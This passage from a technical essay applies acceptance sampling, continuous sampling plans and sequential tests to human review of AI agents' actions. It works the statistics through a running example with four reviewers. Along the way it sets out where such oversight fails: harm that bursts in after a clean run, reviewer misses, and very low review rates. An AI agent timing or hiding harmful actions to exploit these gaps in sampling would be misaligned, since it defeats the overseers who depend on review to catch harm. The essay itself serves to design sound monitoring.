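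The reviewer therefore needs information that the classifier lacks. Some of it is in the output of the agent's tools, which may show who owns the job the agent wants to cancel. The rest is what the user meant but didn't say. A hired reviewer can't know that the user meant only their own files, so when the scope is unclear, the request should go to the person who gave the agent the task.

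## Sampling finished work in batches with stated risks

In the running example, a filter chooses which 2,000 actions the four reviewers judge each day, and the other 18,000 run without review. The company can check a random sample of the finished work to estimate how much harm it contains. *Acceptance sampling* uses the number of harmful actions in the sample to decide whether to accept or reject the whole batch, or *lot*.

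The method comes from telephone manufacturing. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, on tianpan.co, recounts that Western Electric made more equipment in the 1920s than it could inspect piece by piece, so statisticians at Bell Laboratories worked out how much of each batch to check. Harold F. Dodge and Harry Romig contributed the statistical theory. During the Second World War the US military adopted the method in its purchasing rules, the MIL-STD-105 series, which *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (2024) describes as the basis of today's international standard, ISO 2859. The current edition is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), which replaced the 1999 edition in January. ("By attributes" means each item either passes or fails.) The standard covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so it fits a log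 of agent actions fairly naturally.

### Two levels and two risks

In the running example, a lot is one day's finished work, or about 20,000 actions. It includes both the actions the filter let run and those the reviewers approved.

The company first chooses an acceptable and an unacceptable share of harmful actions. It wants to accept nearly every lot at or below the acceptable share and reject nearly every lot at or above the unacceptable share. Suppose it picks 0.1% and 1%, or 20 and 200 harmful actions in a lot of 20,000.

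The company also sets the *producer's risk*, the chance of rejecting a lot at the acceptable share, and the *consumer's risk*, the chance of accepting a lot at the unacceptable share. FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, a manual for the international food trade, gives 5% and 10% as the usual values. Here the producer is the team that runs the agents, and the consumer is anyone harmed by the work that gets through. Both may work for the same company. According to Quality Magazine, "supplier" in the new ISO edition's revised rules includes internal suppliers that pass work from one process to another.

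### Deriving the operating characteristic curve

A *sampling plan* (n, c) means that reviewers check n actions and accept the lot if at most c are harmful. Suppose a share p of a large lot is harmful. The chance of drawing k harmful actions and then n − k harmless ones, in that order, is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The harmful ones could turn up at any positions in the sample, and there are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to place them. Multiplying the two gives the chance of exactly k harmful actions, and adding up the cases from 0 to c gives the chance of accepting the lot:

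P_a(p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, …, c

The *operating characteristic curve* plots P_a against p. The 1999 edition of the ISO standard printed these curves for every plan, but the new edition explains how to compute them.

FAO describes a search for a plan that meets both risk limits. The search starts with c = 0 and raises n until the consumer's risk is low enough. If the producer's risk is then too high, the search raises c by one and continues.

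With c = 0, the chance of accepting a lot with 1% harm is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 10% at n = ln 0.10 / ln 0.99 = 229.1, so the sample size must be 230. But the chance of accepting a good lot, with 0.1% harm, is then only 0.999²³⁰ = 79.4%, so the producer's risk is 20.6%, about four times the limit.

With c = 1, the consumer's risk falls to 10% at n = 388, but the producer's risk is 5.8%, which is slightly too high. With c = 2, reaching 10% takes 531 actions, and the producer's risk drops to 1.7%. The Poisson formula, a common approximation, gives 532, which the company in the example uses.

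A hand calculation confirms the plan (532, 2). If 1% of the lot is harmful, the chances of drawing none, one and two harmful actions are 0.48%, 2.56% and 6.86%, a total of 9.9%. If 0.1% is harmful, the chances are 58.7%, 31.3% and 8.3%, a total of 98.3%.

| Harmful share of the lot | Harmful actions in 20,000 | Accepted under (532, 2) | Accepted under (230, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10 | 99.7% | 89% |
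| 0.1% | 20 | 98% | 79% |
| 0.2% | 40 | 91% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 50% | 32% |
| 1% | 200 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 400 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Checking 532 actions at 33.2 seconds each takes 4.9 hours. This check detects breakdowns well but measures ordinary quality poorly. A batch with 100 harmful actions, ten times what the company is willing to let through in a day, has an even chance of passing.

A sharper plan, with a smaller ratio between the two levels, needs a much larger sample. In an FAO example, a customer can use discoloured milk powder as long as no more than 20% of it is bad. If the maker wants lots with 5% bad powder to pass, 38 samples are enough, but the plan needs 109 if lots with 10% must pass and 500 if lots with 15% must pass. In the running example, telling 0.1% from 0.2% would take about 12,400 actions with c = 18 by the binomial formula. The real number would be somewhat smaller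 because the sample is a large share of the 20,000-action lot.

Published tables can hide this problem because many list plans by *acceptance quality limit* (AQL), roughly the acceptable share of defective items, and give less information about the unacceptable share. Under the food standard for canned salmon, with an AQL of 6.5%, an inspector may open 50 cans from a lot of 500 and reject the lot if more than seven are defective. FAO calculates that this plan still accepts one lot in ten when 22.4% of the cans are defective. A company should compute a published plan's whole curve before relying on it.

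### Why people like zero, and what it costs

Any sampling plan can accept faulty goods, including one with c = 0. The plan (230, 0) passes a lot with 20 harmful actions 79% of the time, and when it does, the reviewers have found none of them. FAO attributes the popularity of c = 0 plans partly to the feeling that a plan with c above zero accepts faulty goods.

The number c determines only whether the lot is accepted. If reviewers find two harmful actions in an accepted lot, they still correct both. The company can also decide that a single finding of the most serious kind, such as leaked source code, stops everything regardless of c.

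The smaller sample also saves less work than it seems to, because the company has to check every action in a rejected lot. The average number of checks per lot is

n + (1 − P_a)(N − n)

where N is the lot size. If 0.1% of actions are harmful every day, the plan (532, 2) needs an average of 860 checks a day, or 7.9 hours. The plan (230, 0) needs 4,290, or 39.6 hours, because it rejects about one good lot in five. The four reviewers have only 32 hours between them, so that plan would overload them while the agents were performing acceptably. Dodge and Romig's kind of table deals with this trade-off directly. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Use of Process Oriented AOQL and LTPD Sampling Plans* (2023) lists plans that minimise total inspection for a given level of protection.

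A consumer's risk of 10% means that 10% of bad lots pass, not that 10% of accepted lots are bad. The share of accepted lots that are bad also depends on how often bad lots occur. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* illustrates this with a plan that rejects 5% of good lots and accepts 25% of bad ones. If 20% of all lots are bad, 6.2% of the accepted ones are bad. If only 4% are bad, that share falls to 1.1%, but 61.5% of the rejected lots are good.

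Suppose that in the running example the harm rate is 1% on one day in 50 and 0.1% on all other days. Under the (532, 2) plan, about one accepted lot in 490 is bad, and 48% of rejected lots are false alarms. Under the (230, 0) plan, 92% of rejected lots are false alarms. If about nine in ten rejections are false alarms, people will probably stop taking them seriously.

### Sample size matters more than percentage

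Many teams review a fixed percentage of the work, but how much protection this gives depends heavily on the size of the lot. Suppose 1% of the items in every lot are harmful, and a company checks 1% of each lot and accepts the lot only if it finds no harmful items.

| Lot size | Bad lot accepted if 1% is checked | Bad lot accepted if 230 actions are checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 82% (20 checked) | 8.6% |
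| 20,000 | 13% (200 checked) | 9.8% |
| 200,000 | almost never (2,000 checked) | 9.9% |

The right-hand column barely changes because what matters is the number of chances to draw something harmful. The exact formula for a lot of N actions, K of them harmful, is the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

The hypergeometric formula accounts for each draw removing an action from the lot. When the sample is a small part of the lot, this makes almost no difference, so the binomial formula is close enough. Both formulas assume that reviewers pick actions individually and at random. Reviewers who pick whole sessions, or whatever looks suspicious, need other methods.

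Very low percentages can also mislead, since they can be adequate when the volume is large. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. In one estimate, it says humans review 0.00005% to 0.0001% of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, or about 50 transcripts. If those 50 were a random sample and all were clean, they would show only that fewer than about 6% of transcripts had problems. A clean random sample of 0.01% of 50 million transcripts, or 5,000, would lower that limit to 0.06%. The estimate is alarming because only about 50 transcripts are reviewed.

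In small lots, the sample has to be a large share of the lot. If a lot has 300 actions and three are harmful, reviewers must check 161 of them for a 90% chance of finding at least one. *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive* (Bernburg and Klauenberg, 2025) studies tests that destroy the sample, so that only the rest of the lot matters, and finds that standard plans protect small remainders badly. For a lot of 90 items, the standard ISO plan with a 2% limit checks 50 and allows no failures. If every number of faulty items was equally likely beforehand, a lot that passes still has a 44% chance of containing at least one faulty item among the other 40. Reviewing an agent's action doesn't destroy it, but the company corrects any harm it finds in the sample, so its main concern is also the actions it didn't review.

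All this favours large lots, but a daily lot keeps the morning's work waiting until evening. Hourly lots of 2,500 would release it sooner, but each would need a sample of about 500 for the same consumer's risk, and eight such samples would take 37 hours of review a day.

A large lot can also mix good work with bad. Suppose one workflow makes 1,000 of the day's actions and an update causes 10% of them to be harmful, while the other 19,000 actions stay at 0.1%. The harmful share for the whole day is 0.6%, and (532, 2) would accept the lot 39% of the time. If the workflow had its own lot, a sample of only 50 would miss the problem less than once in 200 times. ISO intends its plans for a series of lots from one producer using one process, and says to apply them separately to each producer or process if there are several. tianpan.co likewise recommends that each lot of agent work contain only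 one kind, such as a week's software updates or a day's summaries of support tickets. A new model version is arguably a new process too, so its actions should not share a lot with the old version's.

### What a clean sample proves

Sometimes the company wants to state a limit on the harm, for instance to a customer or an insurer. If reviewers check n random actions and find nothing, the harmful share could still be as high as p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ of such a clean result. Setting this to 5% gives the *zero-findings bound* at 95% confidence:

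n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

According to FAO, a sample of 60 items with no faults shows that no more than 5% are faulty. Lowering that limit to 2% requires 150 fault-free items, and 1% requires 300. Showing that fewer than one action in 10,000 is harmful takes about 30,000 reviews that find no harmful actions. At 33.2 seconds each, that is 277 reviewer-hours, or almost nine full days for the team of four.

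That sample is larger than a day's lot, so the claim would cover the agents' work over several days, provided nothing important changed in that time. In a single lot of 20,000 actions, a rate of one in 10,000 amounts to two actions. Reviewers would need to check about 15,500 of the 20,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those two.

The test is also likely to succeed only if the agents' true rate is well below the limit. All 30,000 reviews would come up clean only 22% of the time if the true rate were one in 20,000, half the limit, and 74% of the time if it were one in 100,000.

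To show that it meets its own limit of ten undetected harmful actions a day, or 0.05%, the company would need about 6,000 reviews that find no harmful actions. Daily samples of 532 would supply that many reviews in 12 working days. But the filter and reviewers in the example let through about 6.4 harmful actions a day, so 6,000 reviews would include about two on average, and the team would have to sample for longer to show that it was within the limit.

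FAO's method still gives a range when the sample contains harmful actions. Two harmful actions in a sample of 532 suggest a share of 0.38%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 1.35%. The plan accepts that lot, which could hold from 9 to 270 harmful actions.

The same calculation gives the number of checks needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question AI developers about work their AI systems have done, to test whether the people responsible understand it. The paper calculates how many random audits this would take, assuming that failures are independent. The first three rows below come from the paper, and the last two extend the calculation to the rates in the running example.

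| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The figure of 230 for a 1% failure rate also comes from the zero-acceptance plan. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that a modest budget of 17 audits per quarter would almost certainly reveal a problem affecting 25% of the work. If the problem affected 1% of the work, 17 audits would find it only 16% of the time. They acknowledge that at low failure rates auditors need clues about where to look.

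### Correcting for fallible reviewers

The calculations so far assume that reviewers judge every sampled action correctly. FAO makes the same assumption in its milk powder example, where inspectors compare samples with a reference powder. The assumption is much less safe for agent actions.

Misses are the simpler error to correct. If reviewers recognise a share d of harmful actions, a random action produces a true finding with probability pd instead of p. To get the same number of findings, the team has to divide the sample size by d:

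| Detection probability d | Bad lot (1% harm) accepted with 532 checks | Sample needed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.9% | 532 | 4.9 h |
| 75.8% | 23% | 702 | 6.5 h |
| 13.6% | 96% | about 3,900 | 36 h |

With d at 13.6%, the uncorrected plan would accept nearly every lot containing ten times the acceptable harm. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's trial, in which people answered prompts while doing other work. Reviewers who calmly examine a sample afterwards should do better, and the company can measure their d by seeding the sample with test actions. If it has only the 50 earlier seeds, which put d between 63% and 86%, a cautious planner would use 63% and check 844 actions.

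The zero-findings bound needs the same correction. With d at 75.8%, the 30,000 clean reviews become 39,600, or 365 hours.

False alarms do more damage to the plan. At a false-alarm rate of 14.2%, reviewers would flag about 75 harmless actions in a sample of 532, so with c = 2 the company would reject every lot. Raising c to allow for the false alarms would not be enough, because reviewers would flag 14.3% of a good lot and 14.8% of a bad one. Telling those apart with the stated risks would take about 34,500 reviews, more than the lot contains.

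So somebody has to carefully check each flagged action again before it counts as a finding. A sample of 702 would contain about 100 flagged actions. At five minutes each, the second checks would take 8.3 hours, longer than the first reviews, and bring the total to 14.8 hours a day. After approving the 2,000 actions the filter sends them, the four reviewers have 13.6 hours left between them. They can review the sample when few actions are waiting for approval, but the company would still be about 1.2 hours of reviewer time short each day.

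The second check has to be very accurate. If the second checker wrongly confirmed one in 100 false alarms, each lot would have one false finding on average, and the chance of rejecting a good lot would rise from 1.7% to about 20%. If the checker also dismissed 5% of the true findings, the effective d would fall from 75.8% to 72%, and the sample would have to grow to 739.

The second check should therefore be a different kind of check from the first. In their study of long agent runs, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a specific fault. A second checker should open the file the agent changed, confirm who received the message, or compare the action with the user's original request. It also helps if the checker doesn't know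 how confident the first reviewer was.

### What happens to a rejected lot

When factory inspectors reject a lot, someone checks every item in it. For a rejected lot of agent work, the company has to hold the lot, check the rest of it, undo the harm, and suspend whatever caused it.

While a lot is on hold, none of its pending actions should take effect, so the company doesn't merge the code changes or release the payments. Later work that builds on the lot has to wait as well. Under the scheme Bodkin and colleagues propose, a failed audit pauses the release of every system that depends on the audited work. If the audit meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold as though it had failed. A review team needs a similar rule for unfinished samples, because otherwise a lot would pass just because the reviewers were busy.

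**Checking the rest** would, in the example, mean reviewing another 19,468 actions, which would take 180 hours. That would occupy all four reviewers for more than five and a half days, while five more lots arrived. The company can shorten the work by looking first for actions that share something with the ones it found, such as the same agent, tool or instruction. It then loses the assurance of a full check, so it should take a new sample from the remainder before releasing it. It may also need to check earlier work. In tianpan.co's example, a reviewer who finds three bad pull requests in a sample of 50 reads all the others in the batch and audits what the same workflow recently merged.

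**Undo.** The team restores files, cancels queued payments and withdraws permissions where it can.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke the agent's access to tools and roll back staged actions, which the agent has prepared but which haven't taken effect. Bodkin and colleagues would escalate the response with each failure. After repeated failures, a unit would lose the right to release its work, and the company would have to roll back the affected releases.

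Suspension also affects the workload. If the fault persists, each later lot has a 90% chance of failing, and a team that needs more than five days for each full check can't catch up while the agents keep working.

### Average outgoing quality

Checking and correcting rejected lots improves the work as a whole. The *average outgoing quality* (AOQ) is the mean harmful share left after this has happened. Suppose at first that all checks are perfect and the team can correct everything it finds. In an accepted lot, harm remains only among the N − n unchecked actions, a share p of which are harmful. A rejected lot has none left. Averaging over many lots with the same p gives

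AOQ = p × P_a(p) × (N − n)/N

For (532, 2) and lots of 20,000, if 0.1% of incoming actions are harmful, an average of 0.096% are still harmful after inspection, because the company accepts almost every lot and corrects very little. If 2% are harmful, the average falls to only 0.003%, because almost every lot fails and someone corrects it. The worst case is when about 0.43% of incoming actions are harmful. A lot then has 85 harmful actions and passes 60% of the time, which leaves an average of 0.25%, or 50 harmful actions a day.

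This maximum, the *average outgoing quality limit* (AOQL), is an average over many lots. It is attractive because it seems to hold however badly the agents behave, but a single lot with 1% harmful actions that happens to pass still contains about 195 of them. Even the average of 50 a day is five times the company's limit.

The guarantee also depends on perfect checking. If reviewers miss a share 1 − d of the harm, they leave that share behind in rejected lots too. The formula becomes

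AOQ = p × [P_a(1 − nd/N) + (1 − P_a)(1 − d)]

where P_a now allows for misses as well. With d at 75.8% and the larger sample of 702, an incoming share of 1% leaves 0.31%, and 2% leaves 0.49%, which is almost double the supposed maximum. After that the harm left behind keeps growing at about a quarter of the incoming share, with no upper limit. A company that wants a real limit therefore has to refuse to release a very bad lot at all, or discard the work and have it done again, instead of relying on people to pick out the harm.

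The formula is wrong for irreversible actions because it subtracts all the harm in a rejected lot, including harm the team can't undo. If a tenth of the harmful actions are irreversible, as in the running example, an incoming share of 2% leaves 0.2% even with perfect checking, instead of 0.003%. If all of them are irreversible, the outgoing share equals the incoming share, p, under any plan. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring such unrecovered effects and their cost separately.

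Even a reversible action has usually done some harm by the time the lot closes. If an agent wrongly blocks a customer's account at nine in the morning and the team unblocks it that evening, the action counts as corrected in the AOQ, but the customer has gone a day without access. The AOQ is therefore a fair measure only for work that waits until the sample is complete. For actions that take effect at once, the company should report how many harmful ones ran and how long each stayed in effect.

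## Adjusting the sampling rate on a continuous stream

Daily lots make work wait until the lot's sample is checked, and agents produce a stream of actions with no natural points at which to divide it into lots. *Continuous sampling plans*, which don't use lots, raise or lower the share of actions that reviewers check based on what they have just found.

### Dodge's plan

Harold Dodge, one of the originators of lot sampling, published the first continuous plan in 1943. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, surveys this plan and its many descendants. Applied to agents, it works like this:

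1. Check every action until i in a row are clean.
2. Then check only a share f of actions, chosen at random.
3. When one of those turns out to be harmful, go back to step 1.

Reviewers block or correct every harmful action they find. The number i is the *clearance number*.

To work out how much checking this takes, let p be the harmful share, let q = 1 − p, and assume that actions are independent of one another. An attempt at a clean run of i actions succeeds with probability qⁱ, so reviewers need 1/qⁱ attempts on average. Each attempt ends at the first harmful action or after i clean ones, which takes (1 − qⁱ)/p actions on average. Full checking therefore lasts

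u = (1 − qⁱ)/(p qⁱ)

actions. During sampling, an action has a chance fp of being both checked and harmful, so sampling lasts v = 1/(fp) actions. The average share checked is

F = (u + fv)/(u + v) = f/(f + (1 − f)qⁱ)

and the average outgoing quality is p(1 − F). With i = 500 and f = 10%, the formulas give these averages:

| Harmful share | Full checking lasts | Sampling lasts | Share checked | Harmful share let through |
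|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 649 actions | 10,000 actions | 15% | 0.085% |
| 0.5% | 2,252 actions | 2,000 actions | 58% | 0.21% |
| 1% | 15,120 actions | 1,000 actions | 94% | 0.056% |

The last column assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that every action waits for approval during full checking.

The plan lets reviewers respond quickly when harmful actions become more common. If the harmful share in the running example jumps from 0.1% to 1% during sampling, reviewers find the first harmful action after about 1,000 actions, or 24 minutes. By then, about nine others have got through. With a daily lot, reviewers wouldn't detect the jump until the evening.

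It does much less for ordinary quality. In the worst case, about 0.42% of actions are harmful before review and 0.22% after it, which leaves 44 harmful actions a day. Lowering that maximum to the company's limit of ten a day would require an i of about 2,200, and reviewers would then check half of all actions even if only 0.1% were harmful. No choice of i and f avoids this, because when the harmful share is constant, checking a random fraction of actions removes only that fraction of the harmful ones.

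Hryniewicz reports that if the harmful share never changes, the cheapest policy is to check everything when the share is above a *break-even quality* of c/(s − r) and nothing when it is below. Here c is the cost of a check, s the cost of letting a harmful action through and r the cost of correcting one. With a 55-cent check, $500 of damage and negligible correction costs, break-even is 0.11%, just above the example's normal rate. Sampling is worth its cost because it reveals when the harmful share has crossed the break-even point.

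Dodge's worst-case figure also relies on a constant harmful share. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, but a different one:

(1/f − 1)/(1/f + i)

In the example this is 9/510, or 1.8%, eight times the earlier maximum. The figure applies to a stream that is harmless throughout full checking and entirely harmful once sampling starts. On average, 500 clean actions are followed by ten harmful ones, and reviewers catch only the last. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, studied variants that handle such bursts better. In one, the inspector checks one item from each segment of the stream and, if it is bad, checks the rest of the segment too. At f = 10% this adds only nine reviews per finding, but it helps only if someone can still stop or undo those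 nine actions.

### Full checking and the queue

Dodge's plan suits factories that can bring in more inspectors. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military quality standard, permits continuous sampling only where there are enough space, equipment and staff to inspect everything when required. The company in the example doesn't meet that condition because its agents take 2,500 actions an hour and its four reviewers can check only 434, even if they do nothing else.

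| Harmful share | Reviews required per hour | Utilisation of four reviewers | Agents' speed if they wait for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 387 | 0.9 | 77% |
| 0.5% | 1,442 | 3.3 | 28% |
| 1% | 2,360 | 5.4 | 18% |

The plan creates more review work when more of the agents' actions are harmful. At a 1% harm rate, reviewers are supposed to check 94% of actions, which lets through 11 of the 200 harmful actions a day, or 0.056% of all actions. If the software instead let actions run unreviewed when the four reviewers couldn't keep up, they would check only 17%, and 165 harmful actions a day would get through. The plan therefore provides the protection Dodge's formula predicts only if the agents slow down to the reviewers' pace.

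Even the average load of 0.9, which looks manageable, combines two very different loads. Sampling requires 250 reviews an hour, which keeps the team 58% busy. Full checking requires 2,500 an hour, almost six times what the team can do, and on a healthy stream it starts about twice a day.

**Throttling** means slowing the agents until the reviewers can keep up. At 0.1% harm, an average period of full checking takes the four reviewers an hour and a half. The next 10,000 actions then run at full speed in four hours. Over both periods, the agents complete 10,649 actions in the time they would otherwise need for about 13,700, hence the 77% in the table. An approval gate slows the agents somewhat automatically, but the company also has to stop launching new ones, or the queue will keep growing. Throttling avoids the load limit that Wang and Rachev proved by lowering the arrival rate, which they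 take as given, but it leaves some work unfinished.

The company can limit the slowdown by running a separate plan for each workflow. Suppose it has 20 workflows of 1,000 actions a day each. With one under full checking and the others sampled at 10%, the reviewers are 84% busy and no workflow has to slow down. With two under full checking, the load is 110%, so the company would need to slow only those two, and only slightly. The drawback is that a workflow this size takes at least half a day to produce 500 clean actions.

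**Reserve reviewers** let the agents keep their speed. Full checking needs at least 24 people, so the company would have to call in 20 more for about a quarter of an hour, twice a day, even when nothing was wrong. A smaller reserve of four may be more practical. It would halve the time full checking takes and raise the throttled speed at 0.1% harm from 77% to 90%. Reserve reviewers need the same training and seeded test actions as the regular team, because an untrained reserve could end full checking by missing harm.

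**Suspension** stops the agents altogether. Under *MIL-STD-1235C* (1988), a now-cancelled US military standard for continuous sampling, inspectors stopped and someone took corrective action once full checking had lasted for a set number of items. A cap of 2,000 actions would work well in the example. Only about 0.3% of full-checking periods on a healthy stream would reach it, compared with 90% if 1% of actions were harmful. The four reviewers would reach the cap in 4.6 hours, so they would usually know the same day that waiting for a clean run was pointless.

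Throttling is the sensible first response because it needs no extra staff and gives reviewers time to find out what is wrong. Reserve reviewers make sense when delays are harmful, as in customer service. Neither should replace the cap, since checking a broken workflow for days takes up reviewers' time without fixing it.

The company can also reduce unnecessary returns to full checking. Dodge and a colleague proposed a second plan, CSP-2, in 1951, under which reviewers keep sampling after a first finding and return to full checking only if they find another within the next k sampled items. With k = 500, a healthy stream goes back to full checking every 1.8 days instead of twice a day, and the throttled speed rises from 77% to 92%. But if the harmful share jumps to 1%, about 18 harmful actions get through before full checking starts, twice as many as under the first plan. A third version, CSP-3,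 adds an immediate check of the next four items to catch a sudden breakdown sooner.

All these figures assume that the reviewers have no other work. If they also approve the 2,000 actions a day that the filter escalates, they could run Dodge's plan on the other 18,000 with f = 5%. With only two harmful actions among those 18,000, average utilisation would be 85%.

### What counts as a clean check

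Reviewers who miss harm weaken the plan twice. They let harmful actions through during full checking, and each miss also brings them closer to the clean run that ends it. If F(pd) is the share checked when reviewers recognise only a share d of the harm, the harmful share let through becomes

p(1 − d F(pd))

When 1% of actions are harmful and reviewers detect 75.8% of the harmful actions they check (d = 75.8%), they check 83% of all actions, and undetected harmful actions make up 0.37% of the total. With perfect detection, those figures would be 94% and 0.056%. Barnes, Hood and Giannini studied the same problem at Australia's border in *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk*. They found that when inspectors can miss things, designs that assume perfect detection do not necessarily reduce risk.

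False alarms cause the opposite problem. At the example's false-alarm rate of 14.2%, reviewers would practically never approve 500 harmless actions in a row, so here too only confirmed findings can restart the count. If each second check takes five minutes, the average time per reviewed action rises from 33 to 76 seconds. If the same four people do both the reviews and the second checks, utilisation on a healthy stream rises from 0.9 to 2.0.

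The company also has to decide which approvals count towards the 500. Australia has dealt with a similar question in its import inspections. Under the Department of Agriculture's *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)*, once an importer passes a set number of interventions in a row, officers select only some goods at random. A failure returns the rate to 100%. For whole dried allspice, an older list from the department sets five passes and then a 5% rate. Until June 2026, document checks on uninspected goods could count towards an importer's inspection record. DAFF's *Operational improvements to the Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)* (2026) announced that only inspections would count for several animal products. By the same logic, approvals by a classifier or a timeout should not count towards the 500 clean actions.

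Full checking itself needs some supervision. The *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* includes a procedure for *ineffective screening*, which occurs when a second inspector finds a defect in an item that full checking had passed. A team can test for this by seeding the stream with test actions during full checking.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

A fixed plan such as (532, 2) takes the same number of reviews whether the evidence is clear or ambiguous. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, developed in the 1940s, updates a score after every review and stops when the score is high or low enough. It compares two hypotheses, here that the harmful share is p₀ = 0.1% or p₁ = 1%. Each harmful action adds

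ln(p₁/p₀) = ln 10 = 2.303

to the score, and each clean one subtracts

ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)) = 0.00905

With a producer's risk α of 5% and a consumer's risk β of 10%, the team accepts when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.251 and rejects when it rises to ln((1 − β)/α) = 2.890.

If reviewers find nothing harmful, they can accept after 249 reviews (2.251/0.00905). One finding isn't enough to reject, but it raises the number of clean reviews they need to 504. They reject if they have two findings and fewer than about 190 clean reviews. On average, the test takes about 315 reviews when the true harmful share is 0.1% and 225 when it is 1%, compared with 532 for the fixed plan. If the share is in between, the test takes around 400 on average, and a single run can take longer than the fixed plan. The thresholds again assume perfect detection. With d at 75.8%, acceptance takes 329 clean reviews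 instead of 249.

Hryniewicz recommends sequential tests for future continuous plans. One test would determine when to switch from sampling to full checking, and another would determine when to end full checking and either return to sampling or stop the process. The company could use Wald's test this way instead of the fixed run of 500.

### Looking at the results too often

A fixed plan's error rates hold only if the team looks at the results once, at the planned sample size, so looking early to reduce the number of reviews raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the team checks after every review and raises an alarm whenever a healthy stream would have less than a 5% chance of producing so many findings so soon. The alarm goes off if the first finding comes within 51 reviews, the second within 355, the third within 818 or the fourth within 1,366. On a healthy stream, each of these events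 has a chance of about 5%, but the chance of at least one of them is 13%, and it keeps growing as the reviews continue.

Repeating a failed test is just as misleading. The plan (230, 0) accepts a lot in which 1% of actions are harmful 9.9% of the time. If the team draws another 230 actions after each failure, it has a 41% chance of accepting the same bad lot within five attempts.

*Anytime-valid* tests allow for continual looking. A simple one starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 10 for every harmful action and by 0.99/0.999 for every clean one. While the true harmful share is 0.1%, the expected multiplier is

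0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × (0.99/0.999) = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can look after every review, stop early or continue for years, and its total risk of a false alarm stays below 5%. Two harmful actions with no more than 177 clean ones set off the alarm.

Another method divides the permitted error among the looks in advance. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, allots about 61% of it to the first decision period, 15% to the second, 7% to the third and so on, in proportion to 1/t². The shares never add up to more than the permitted error, but because they shrink, later looks need stronger evidence.

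The simple score also reacts slowly after a long run of clean reviews. After 1,000 of them it has fallen to about 0.0001, so reviewers would have to find six harmful actions in quick succession to trigger an alarm, instead of two. A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below its starting value. False alarms then recur, so the company chooses a threshold that keeps them far enough apart.

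| Rule for returning to full checking | Reviews before a return, 0.1% harm | Reviews before a return, 1% harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge's first plan | 1,000 | 100 |
| CSP-2 with k = 500 | 3,540 | 201 |
| CUSUM with threshold 20 | about 7,000 | about 220 |

The CUSUM gives false alarms half as often as CSP-2 and reacts to a bad stream almost as fast. Hryniewicz reports a similar advantage in a comparison of plans with equal average outgoing quality limits.

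When a team changes its sampling rate, the harmful share among checked actions overstates the share in the whole stream, because reviewers check far more actions in bad periods. Counting each action from a 10% sample ten times, and each action from full checking once, corrects most of this bias. Decrouez and Robinson, in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, show that a smaller bias remains even when quality is constant, because the plan's stopping points depend on the findings. By their formula, an estimate at 0.1% harm would be about 3% too high after ten cycles of Dodge's plan.

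### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

A company that keeps daily lots can also adjust its checking to recent results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* charts the classic rules:

| Current level | What happened | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 of 5 consecutive batches rejected | Tightened |
| Normal | 10 consecutive batches accepted | Reduced |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive batches accepted | Normal |
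| Tightened | 5 consecutive batches remain on tightened | Discontinue inspection |
| Reduced | 1 batch rejected | Normal |

These rules strengthen a fixed plan where it is weakest. Under (532, 2), each lot from a stream with 0.5% harm passes half the time, but at least two of the first five lots fail with 81% probability. If tightened inspection allows at most one harmful action in 532, each later lot has only a 26% chance of passing, so five passes in a row are very unlikely. The rule for discontinuing is harsh on good agents, though. Each lot from a healthy stream passes this tightened plan 90% of the time, but all five lots pass only 59% of the time. The company may prefer to stop after a set number of failures.

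For continuous sampling, *MIL-STD-1916* bases the switch from normal to tightened inspection on the number of defects found within a certain number of inspections. Inspection can return to normal only after a long enough period without defects and after someone has corrected their cause. The standard applies these rules separately to each characteristic or group of characteristics. A company could likewise tighten its checks for leaked credentials without changing those for wrong deletions.

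### Restarting after a change

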